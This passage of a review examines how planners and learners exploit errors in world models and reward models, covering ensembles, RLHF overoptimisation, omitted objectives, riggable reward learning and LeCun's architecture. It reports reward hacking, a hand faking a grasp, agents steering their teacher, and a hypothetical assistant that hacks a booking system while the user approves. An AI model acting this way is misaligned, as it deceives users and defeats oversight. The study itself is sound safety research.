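|--|--|--|--|--|
| Planner with the policy's suggestions | 596 | 531 | 4,348 | 0.67 |
| Policy alone | 564 | 458 | 2,117 | 1.00 |
| Planner with random starts | 554 | 7 | 842 | 0.70 |

Searching with the model doubled the reward on the reaching task but reduced the success rate on the button-press task. When the planner started from random sequences, it earned almost no reward on humanoid running, even though it examined far more plans. The model was evidently useful for improving behaviour that was already good. The planner may have failed from random starts because it exploited the model's errors, or because a good running movement is hard to find among so many possible ones. The table does not show which, and each figure comes from only three random seeds.

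In another of Spieler and Behnke's comparisons, the standard planner calls the model 9,216 times per step and theirs calls it 15 times. The standard planner did better with a weak policy, averaging 657 against 433 on one group of tasks, but theirs did better with a strong policy, by about 20% on average over all tasks. Longer horizons and more rounds of adjustment lowered the reward in some environments, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that the model's inaccuracy may be the reason.

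Replanning from the current state assumes that the agent knows what that state is. Agents built on language models often rely on their own earlier conclusions and tool results, so an early mistake can pass into every later plan. Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent such an agent's task as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results or decisions and whose links are the dependencies between them. They track errors in both the nodes and the links, and either kind of error can cause the other.

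For example, suppose each of two kinds of error shrinks to 80% of its size per step but also adds 30% of its size to the other. If both start at 1, both are 1.1 after one step and 1.21 after two. Each would die out by itself, but together they grow by 10% per step. The most visible error may therefore be a late result of a smaller one.

Song and Cai's method, ReCore, looks for a small connected group of nodes whose repair would reduce this growth the most, and gives only that group to a language model to correct. On synthetic graphs, it matched the failure recovery of a method that gave the language model the whole graph, and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per successful repair. However, it needs an estimate of the error at each step, which a real agent may not have. It also works by repairing the record of a failed attempt, so if a false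 belief about how a tool works caused the mistake, the agent can make it again in the next task.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another approach keeps the model fixed but tries to give the planner an estimate of where the model is unreliable. The usual method is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where there are too few data to constrain them, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

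Suppose five networks all assign an ordinary plan a value of 15. Four of them assign an unusual plan a value of 10, which is correct, and the fifth assigns it 60. A planner that uses only the fifth network chooses the unusual plan. Averaging the five networks lowers that plan's value to 20, but this is still above 15, so the planner still chooses it. Subtracting the standard deviation, also 20, reduces the value to zero, and the planner chooses the ordinary plan. But if all five networks make the same mistake, neither averaging nor subtracting the standard deviation helps.

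*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) summarises three methods for agents that must learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO lowers the predicted return where an ensemble of models disagrees. MOReL stops a simulated run once the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly. All three give up possible good behaviour outside the data to avoid the model's errors there.

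Lutter and colleagues reduced exploitation by averaging the predicted reward over an ensemble of five networks. With single-state models, this doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks. But the humanoid still floated, and the planner still tried to push the ball through the cup.

Uncertainty penalties have had mixed results. When Spieler and Behnke removed the penalty from their planner, reward fell by at most about 2.5% on three tasks, and the success rate on the button press rose from 0.67 to 1. Adding the penalty to the standard planner with the weak policy lowered performance in all three groups of tasks.

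In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether uncertainty indicates danger. A simulated robot crosses an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects by measuring distances with lasers (lidar). The planner tries 50 sequences of ten actions and chooses the one with the lowest score. The score is the sum of the predicted final distance from the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and a risk estimate multiplied by a weight. Wang varied only the risk estimate and its weight, keeping the same model and planner. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

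| Risk estimate | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|--|--|--|--|
| The model's uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| A network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time until the robot would come close to an obstacle | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The uncertainty penalty failed because the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to danger. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the model could predict the obstacle's path well, so uncertainty near it was low. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little training data. Over all the states the robot visited, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Avoiding uncertainty therefore moved the robot towards places that were predictable but not necessarily safe.

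The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, so it is better evidence that the penalty did not help than that it did harm. There is also a simpler reason why the other three estimates worked, which is that they supplied a missing part of the objective. With a weight of zero, the objective did not count collisions, so even planning with a perfect model would not have favoured avoiding them. The same omission may explain why better models barely helped. Increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut one model's prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but collisions fell only from 16% to 14%.

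The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the robot exploited errors in its model. It does show that a model's uncertainty can be a poor measure of harm. Someone picking which of two states led to a collision would be right 60% of the time using uncertainty, 50% by guessing, and 97% using the network trained on past collisions. Wang recommends checking any proposed risk estimate against recorded outcomes before using it. Wang limits the finding to tasks where the agent sees only part of the state and harm begins at a sharp boundary, and says that uncertainty penalties work better in smooth, fully visible tasks.

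### Collecting new data between rounds

The best-known methods of 2018 and 2019 combine ensembles with model updating. In ME-TRPO, which Thanard Kurutach and others introduced in 2018, the agent collects real data with its current policy, refits an ensemble of neural networks to the data, improves the policy in simulation, and repeats. Each simulated step uses a randomly chosen network, so the policy can't rely on the mistakes of any one of them. When the policy is improving in too few of the networks, the agent stops training it and collects new data. The agent corrects its model with this data but does not replan.

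In PETS, from Kurtland Chua and others in 2018, the agent replans at every step using an ensemble of learned models and refits the ensemble after every episode. On a simulated running robot, it matched two leading methods that learn without a world model, using 8 times less data than one and 125 times less than the other.

In 2019 Michael Janner and others limited the simulated runs instead. Their method, MBPO, starts each run from a state the agent has actually visited and stops it after 1 to 25 steps, depending on the task. Errors have few steps to build up, and the policy cannot travel far into regions that exist only in the model. On a four-legged simulated robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. Short runs leave out later rewards, so MBPO has to learn an estimate of them, and this estimate can be wrong too.

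These results show that an agent can optimise hard against a learned model and still do well, if it keeps correcting the model with data from its own behaviour. This agrees with Ross and Bagnell's theorem on learning from the planner's own trials. The results do not show how much updating contributes, because each method uses several safeguards at once. A cleaner test would switch replanning and updating on and off separately, with the same planner on the same task. The ablations described so far, including that of Alrasheed and colleagues, change only how the agent plans.

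In 2022 Philipp Wu and others ran the Dreamer algorithm, which trains a policy inside a continually updated world model, on a physical four-legged robot. The robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without anyone resetting it. When the researchers then pushed the robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

### Looking for the model's errors on purpose

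Ordinary refitting lowers the average prediction error on the data, but an optimiser needs only one error that it can use repeatedly. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat model fitting as a game. One player chooses a policy π to make the model's estimate as wrong as possible, and the other chooses the model *M̂* to make this largest error as small as possible:

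min over *M̂* of max over π of |*V*(π, *M*) − *V*(π, *M̂*)|,

where *M* is the real world and *V* is the value of the policy in each. Because of the absolute value, underrating a good policy counts as much as overrating a bad one. The game therefore also targets the pessimistic errors that keep a planner away from better plans.

This objective can favour a model that predicts less accurately overall. If a television in the background of a robot's camera image shows static, a small network trained for accuracy may use much of its capacity to predict the static. The static does not affect the value of any policy, so a model can ignore it without doing worse on this objective.

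Dann and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the game with many rounds. In each round, an opponent picks a policy, and the model player picks a model and pays for its prediction errors in the states that the policy visits. If the model player uses a no-regret method, the average gap between predicted and real value falls to at most

γ*R* / (1 − γ)^(3/2) · √(*L*/2).

Here γ is the discount factor, *R* is the highest reward per step, and *L* is the best single model's average loss, summed over a policy's discounted run. More rounds therefore cannot remove an error shared by every available model.

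For example, suppose a world has no randomness and the best model always gives the true next state a probability of 99.9%. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, *L* is about 0.01 and the limit is 2.0, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 221, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is much tighter for this model, at 0.09 with γ = 0.9, but it depends on the model's worst prediction anywhere, whereas the new limit depends only on the average loss under the policies that the opponent tries.

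Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues train one whose reward is the model's prediction error. Training steers this policy to where the model is most wrong, and the next fit includes the data it collects there. They prove that the model's error about the value of any policy is at most a constant times the total prediction error such a policy can collect. They warn that the guarantees based on the collected data fail if those data do not cover the states that an exploiting policy would visit.

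The first tests of the method used five simulated robots and started with data that contained few examples of difficult events such as ground contact. Compared with ordinary fitting, the method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, this error fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error across all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076. However, the new method had an advantage in this comparison because it collected more data where its model was wrong, while ordinary fitting used only the initial data.

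Dann and colleagues tested exploitation more directly in a second experiment. They gave each method a million steps in the real environment to build its model. They then froze the model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and measured the policy's return in the real environment. The policy came close to the best possible return on all four tasks when trained in their models, but failed on three of them when trained in the ordinary models.

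In the ordinary version, the data came from a policy being trained to earn reward. Such a policy gradually stops visiting places where it does badly, so the model can remain wrong about them, and a new policy may learn to exploit these errors. The two versions also used different fitting methods, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the data alone. It is still good evidence that a model can become hard to exploit without replanning, at least on small tasks.

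Pursuing errors too aggressively also has drawbacks. On a simulated hopping robot, Dann and colleagues weighted the most informative data more heavily, up to a limit of either three or ten times the normal weight. The final error was 0.077 with the limit of three and 0.119 with the limit of ten, compared with 0.140 for ordinary fitting. Results also varied much more between runs with the limit of ten.

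The main difficulty is that the error-seeking policy runs in the real environment. The agent at the cliff would learn about the drop by going over it, and this policy would head for the door because its model is wrong there.

### Correcting the model without acting

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose a way to repair a model without taking any new actions. For example, a planner may route a robot through a maze wall because the model has a false gap there. Anyone who watches the simulated route can see that it is impossible, so the error can be found without sending the robot into the wall.

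In their method, a judge sees two simulated transitions and says which is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that the preferred transition becomes more likely than the other. If the model gives the robot a 60% chance of passing through the wall and a 20% chance of stopping, the implied probability that a judge would prefer "stops" is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Each judgement for "stops" raises this probability. The question must be about realism, because a judge asked which route is better might choose the shortcut through the wall.

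These comparisons carry much less information than observations. In the first experiments, models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy they reached with a thousand observed transitions. The RENEW algorithm therefore starts from a trained model and requests comparisons mainly for states where the models in an ensemble disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10-by-10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Choosing states at random raised it to 93.2% in both. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, comparisons for random states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

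The judge in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' experiments was a program that knew the true transitions, so the results do not show how well people would do. People can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but not a 10% error in friction. The main results also measure prediction accuracy, not the reward a planner gets when it uses the repaired model. In a maze with 200 possible moves, 97.2% accuracy still leaves five or six wrong predictions, and one nonexistent gap in a wall is enough to mislead a planner if it leads to the goal. Choosing questions for the judge by where the models in the ensemble disagree misses any error they all share.

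### What the tasks have in common

Nearly all of these experiments take place in simulators, where failure has minor consequences. When Wang's robot hits an obstacle, the episode ends and a new one begins. The network that best predicted its collisions learned from about 50,000 steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The robot that learned to walk in an hour had no resets, but it could fall over many times without serious damage. The strongest results for model updating therefore come from agents that could make the mistakes they needed to learn from. They do not show what happens when an agent cannot recover from its first serious mistake.

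The laws of motion in these environments also stay the same when the agent changes its policy, and even the moving obstacles in Wang's arena only bounce off the walls. New data therefore bring the model closer to the true laws. In the Phillips-curve example, by contrast, the public changed its behaviour in response to the government's policy, so the same kind of refitting led the government away from the best policy.

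The optimisers in these experiments also run small searches. Wang's planner compares 50 plans at a time, and the planners of Lutter and colleagues compare up to 500. That was enough to make a humanoid float and to get a ball through a cup. Wang varied the number of plans between 20 and 200, a range too narrow to show what a search a million times larger would find. Training a policy inside a model involves a larger search, but ME-TRPO and MBPO add real data at intervals the designers chose, before the policy can move far from the data the model was trained on.

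Outside the laboratory, a variable missing from a model can cause harm before anyone collects data about it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and dragged the person along. A self-driving car updates its plan many times per second, but no new plan could account for a person missing from its model.

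## Does a better world model protect against a wrong objective?

If the robotaxi's model had included the trapped pedestrian, the car could have predicted the injury, but it would have stopped only if its objective counted the injury against driving on. Measurements can reveal errors in the world model but not in the objective. If a model predicts that a room will reach 20 degrees and it reaches 19, the thermometer reading shows that the prediction was wrong. But if the objective is 25 degrees and the people in the room want 20, the room can reach 25 exactly as predicted, and the reading reveals no error. Someone has to complain, and the controller needs a way to take the complaint into account.

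Correcting only the model can therefore do harm. Suppose a video site chooses an amount *u* of sensational content to maximise watch time. True watch time is 4*u* − *u*²/2, but the content also harms viewers by *u*²/2, which the objective leaves out. Subtracting this harm gives the real value, 4*u* − *u*², which is highest at *u* = 2. The site models watch time as *q*·*u* − *u*²/2, and *q* starts at 2 when it should be 4.

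| | Chosen *u* | Predicted watch time | Real watch time | Real value |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Before refitting (*q* = 2) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| After refitting (*q* = 4) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Refitting makes the prediction exact and raises the score by a third, but reduces the real value to zero. The old model protected viewers by accident, because it underestimated how much sensational content would increase watch time. If *q* had started at 6, the planner would have chosen *u* = 6, with a real value of −12, and the same refit would have helped. A better model brings the planner closer to the maximum of its objective, whether or not the real value is high there.

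Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, similarly separate the two problems. Even if a system satisfied its stated objective perfectly, any gap between that objective and what its developers intended would remain.

Even a small gap between the specified objective and the intended one can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward *M* at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a reward of *M*/20 per step at an intermediate stage, which is only a means to the goal, the agent gets the highest average score by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. Planning with a more accurate model would only make the agent surer of this choice.

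Even if a world model is good enough to include people and predict what they want, developers may have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the objective. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind raises this worry in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked the information that anyone cared about it. Language models can now correctly answer whether anyone would care. Dragan considers asking the model a promising approach, but gives an example where a model was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when prompted for an explanation and accepted it when prompted for only a yes or no.

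Observations can correct a prediction of what people will approve of, but they can't determine whether plans should be scored by predicted approval or whose approval should count. Someone has to decide both.

### Learning an objective from comparisons

People often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained agents on human judgements, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person compares two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices, and the agent learns to maximise the scores. If two clips have total scores of 3 and 1, the basic version of the model gives the first an 88% chance of being preferred.

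The judge compares clips, as in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' work on repairing a world model, but picks the better clip rather than the more realistic one. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The early clips showed an unskilled player, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes good play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no judge had compared. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout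 training.

The fixed reward model caused the endless rallies. The two errors discussed in earlier sections cannot explain them, because the agent trained in the real game rather than in a learned model of it, and the judge in this test was a program that compared clips by the game's true score.

### Optimising a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

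The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, so that *d* measures how far training has changed the model's answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*·(α − β·log *d*),

where α reflects the early gains and β the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5, falls to 0.8 at *d* = 10 and becomes negative beyond about 12.

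As in the optimizer's curse example with normal noise, ordinary noise in the reward model would make results worse than predicted but would not cause this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the optimised language model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked after almost the same change in the policy, and the gap between the two scores barely changed. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their formula may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward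 model.

### Retraining the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for *k* rounds that each cover a distance of *d*/*k*. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

*d*·(α − β·log *d* + β·log *k*).

In the example, one round covering a distance of 10 ends with a score of 0.8, while four rounds of 2.5 end with 6.3. The formula also implies that the highest possible score grows in proportion to the number of rounds, though Gao and colleagues say this can hold only up to some maximum number. They add that retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so it does not remove the part of the gap caused by ordinary noise.

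Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining directly. They used a language model with 410 million parameters as the policy, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

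The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but by less each time, and the gains in gold score levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the Kullback-Leibler divergence passed about 200 (a *d* of about 14). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences when each round restarted from the original policy, however the data were combined. Some overoptimisation remained in every version. The distributions of the two scores also moved apart again late in each round, which was only partly visible in the average scores.

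Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. This fits the earlier results on retraining, where old data prevented overcorrection for the most recent errors. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than keeping all the data, although combining their scores came close with the larger reward models.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it limits how far training can go. When each round instead continued from the previous round's final policy, the policy could not recover from overoptimisation in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Correcting the objective therefore does not by itself undo what a policy learned from the wrong one. Continuing from the previous policy was also the closest match to the assumption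 in Gao and colleagues' formula that distances add up, yet it performed worst.

Work from 2026 updates the reward model during training instead of between long rounds. *CoRe* (2026) shows that a video generator's score from a fixed reward model can rise while its image quality falls. The paper attributes this to a lack of supervision on the kinds of video that optimisation produces, and proposes continually refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank". Lowering the learning rate prevents the collapse but somewhat reduces performance, much as slow updating does in adaptive control. The paper avoids the collapse with a small change to the policy update, in tests where a simulator supplied the judgements.

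Online judgements can have the same kind of gap as the shop owner's sales figures. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that if the policy gives the best answer a very low probability, it may never produce that answer for anyone to judge.

Some methods replace part of the human feedback with another model's judgement. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model looks for new ways the policy exploits the reward model and writes rules that penalise them. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), agrees that updating the evaluator alongside the policy reduces the mismatch between them. But it reports that systems that generate all their own rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that human preference data remain necessary. It also warns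 that the policy and the evaluator can settle into a new, hidden form of exploitation. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, since the evaluator approves everything the policy does and nothing inside the loop contradicts it.

### Objectives that leave something out

A reward model can in principle learn every feature that affects the judge's choices. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an objective that can't include everything that matters. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot's objective covers only *J* of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs.

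One of their examples is a site that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with high diversity and well-being.

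| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | Real utility |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out neglected. After the second row, it keeps taking resources from attributes its objective omits, and the site ends up worse than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, it always drives the omitted attributes to their minimum.

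The loss can be much larger if that minimum is lower. Among all possible states at or above a given level of real utility, however bad that level is, one has the highest robot score. If an omitted attribute can still fall in that state, reducing it frees resources to raise the score further. The robot eventually passes that score, and from then on real utility is below the given level.

The argument requires that a highest score exist among the acceptable states and that an omitted attribute be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and diminishing returns on every attribute help to meet it. The theorem also assumes that the robot gets as close as possible to the best achievable score, so inaccurate predictions that kept it from doing so could prevent the loss. Correcting those predictions would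 remove that protection, as it did for the video site.

### When changing the objective helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This isn't enough in the worst case, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next inspection. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off immediately.

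They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to to raise its score. The person gives the robot the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the current gain in utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right objective for now. When all four attributes are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, so no pair is a better choice than another and the person should switch the robot off.

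They prove that optimising each such objective raises real utility within some distance of the current state. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay within that distance until the next inspection, every step is an improvement. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 1 per week. With weekly inspections, the designers stop after four weeks with a utility of 20. If they first look after seven weeks, they find a utility of 14.1, less than the 16 they started with.

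If the robot can also leave all omitted attributes unchanged, and the person keeps giving it the most and least sensitive attributes to trade off, the process reaches the best possible state. This requires utility and resource limits that don't create local maxima where the process could get stuck. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both abilities are hard to build.

The theorem supports the view that frequent correction can limit the harm from a flawed objective, but the person has to supply the information the objective lacks. They must see how well-being is changing and know how much it matters compared with revenue. Checking only revenue and engagement more often would not help. The person must also still be able to change the objective, and act before the robot has moved too far, which may be harder with a more capable optimiser.

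### Steering the teacher

An agent that is still learning its objective may gain by influencing what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the objective is to become a banker, the child gets a reward of 10 for doing so. If the objective is to become a doctor, the reward for doing so is 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother.

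The child still asks the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. It gets 9 by asking her and 1 by asking the father, so it accepts a penalty that is a pure loss under both possible objectives. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected objective.

Improving the agent's world model can make the problem worse. If the child considers every combination of the parents' answers equally likely, it expects the same mixture of objectives from each parent, so the process is unriggable. Once the child can predict the answers, the process becomes riggable.

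In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the agent correctly predicts that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. But until it asks, its objective averages the two careers, so it avoids asking and goes for the banker's money. It expects this plan to score 4.9. Under the objective the parents would have given it, the plan scores −0.1, while going straight to the doctor's stethoscope scores 0.9. The correct prediction doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the agent's objective makes it act on that prediction.

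Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the objectives so that it will want the other side to win. The chance of each objective stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

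A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent can observe but cannot change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one just reveals their shared opinion. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the case of an agent that follows the instruction someone will put in an envelope in an hour, the agent would instead follow the instruction that person would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

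A better world model would help this agent work out the missing message. But nobody ever writes that message, so no later observation can directly show that the agent got it wrong. The developers also have to define in advance what counts as a genuine instruction. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy depends on people doing this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to change.

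### What the judge can see

Model updating can in principle correct any error that leads to a wrong forecast, including a wrong forecast of what people will say when asked. New judgements can correct a reward model that predicts the judge's judgements wrongly, but neither method corrects the judge's own mistakes. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues exclude such mistakes, because they define the gold model's score as correct.

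Human judges make such errors, especially when they see only part of what happened. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Dragan gives the hypothetical example of an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and replaces another diner's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. The assistant may have correctly predicted everything, including the approval, in which case the result would not correct its world model. Asking the same user for feedback after every booking would only reinforce the behaviour.

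A good world model could still help here if the developers used it to inform the judge. It could predict that another diner would arrive and find no table. The user would still have to decide that this mattered, but could then reject the plan before the assistant carried it out.

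## How do proposals for AI built on world models deal with model error?

Some proposals for advanced AI make the world model a separate component, so that people or other components can check a plan's predicted effects and reject bad plans in advance. Yann LeCun expects his proposed agent to correct its model as it acts. David Dalrymple and others want proof, before a system acts, that it will stay safe in every situation its model allows. Yoshua Bengio wants a system that maintains many competing explanations of the data and is cautious about a plan if any plausible explanation predicts harm.

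### LeCun's agent

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. The perception module estimates the current state, the world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the cost module scores those predictions. The actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate which small change to a plan would lower its predicted cost. This makes the search efficient, but equally efficient at finding plans whose predicted cost is low only because the model is wrong.

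LeCun notes that the planning loop is model-predictive control (MPC), though the agent may carry out the first few actions of a plan before it replans. For familiar tasks, it can skip planning and use a policy trained to imitate the planner's earlier choices. If the planner made those choices with a faulty model, the policy will contain the same mistakes until the agent retrains it, even if the model has been corrected.

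The agent updates its world model by comparing the predicted next state with the one it observes. It also trains a critic, the part of the cost module that estimates future costs. The critic learns from remembered states, some of which are the world model's predictions rather than observations, so the model's errors can also make the critic's estimates wrong.

The other part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, never changes. It contains basic drives, such as avoiding dangerous heat or keeping the battery charged, and possibly social ones, such as finding human pain unpleasant. LeCun wants these drives to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. However, the configurator sets how much each drive counts, so it can change the agent's behaviour without changing the drives. Suppose going near a hot stove costs a robot 10 and leaving a meal uncooked costs it 8. With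 equal weights, the robot stays away from the stove. If the configurator halves the weight on heat, going near the stove costs only 5, so the robot goes to it.

LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI". In remarks reported by Crest Africa in August 2025, he said that an AI system's architecture should allow only actions that pursue the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. His examples of guardrails included submission to humans, empathy and "don't run people over". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wanted systems that are safe by design rather than through fine-tuning.

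These guardrails depend on the world model because the planner applies them to predicted states. A rule against running people over blocks a plan only if the model predicts that the plan would run someone over. The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had no trapped person in its model, so this rule would have allowed it to drive on.

### Correcting mistakes as they appear

LeCun lists seven reasons why a prediction may be uncertain. Two concern the world model directly. The model may be unable to represent the situation, which is a structural error, or it may have had too little training data. The other five include randomness in the world and sensors that miss part of it.

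To plan under uncertainty, the agent predicts several possible outcomes for each plan. It can then minimise the average cost, or a combination of the average and the variance. Suppose one plan always costs 4 and another costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. The second has a lower average, 3, but a variance of 9. If the agent adds a fifth of the variance to the average, the second plan scores 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. The number of possible futures grows quickly with the length of the plan, so the agent can examine only some of them. With three possible outcomes per step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 possible futures.

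This protects the agent only from outcomes that its model can generate. If none of the sampled futures contains a fall, the variance will be low even when a fall is possible.

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun, introduced as executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, says that after a wrong prediction the system should adjust its model and probably repeat the experiment. He also wants future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are. If the outcome of an action is uncertain, he says, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct the model if necessary. His example is infants who drop toys from a highchair to find out whether everything falls.

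Deliberate exploration of this kind lets a planner escape from a self-confirming equilibrium, but it is dangerous when an unfamiliar door may open onto a cliff. In his 2022 paper, LeCun recognises the danger of learning by trial and error and proposes that agents first learn as much as possible from observation. He writes that a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down in a turn, whereas a person can predict the skid from everyday knowledge of physics. Similarly, an agent that had watched enough video of things falling might recognise the danger of a cliff without stepping off it. But LeCun says the main open question is how much a system can learn by watching and how much it has to learn by acting.

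He takes a similar view of AI safety as a whole. He has written that engineers make turbojets, cars and rockets reliable through continuous refinement, and that nobody simply "solves" their safety. Engineers can refine a turbojet because they can run it to failure on a test stand, so the comparison is weaker for a system whose first serious failure might happen in use.

### A robot arm with a fixed model

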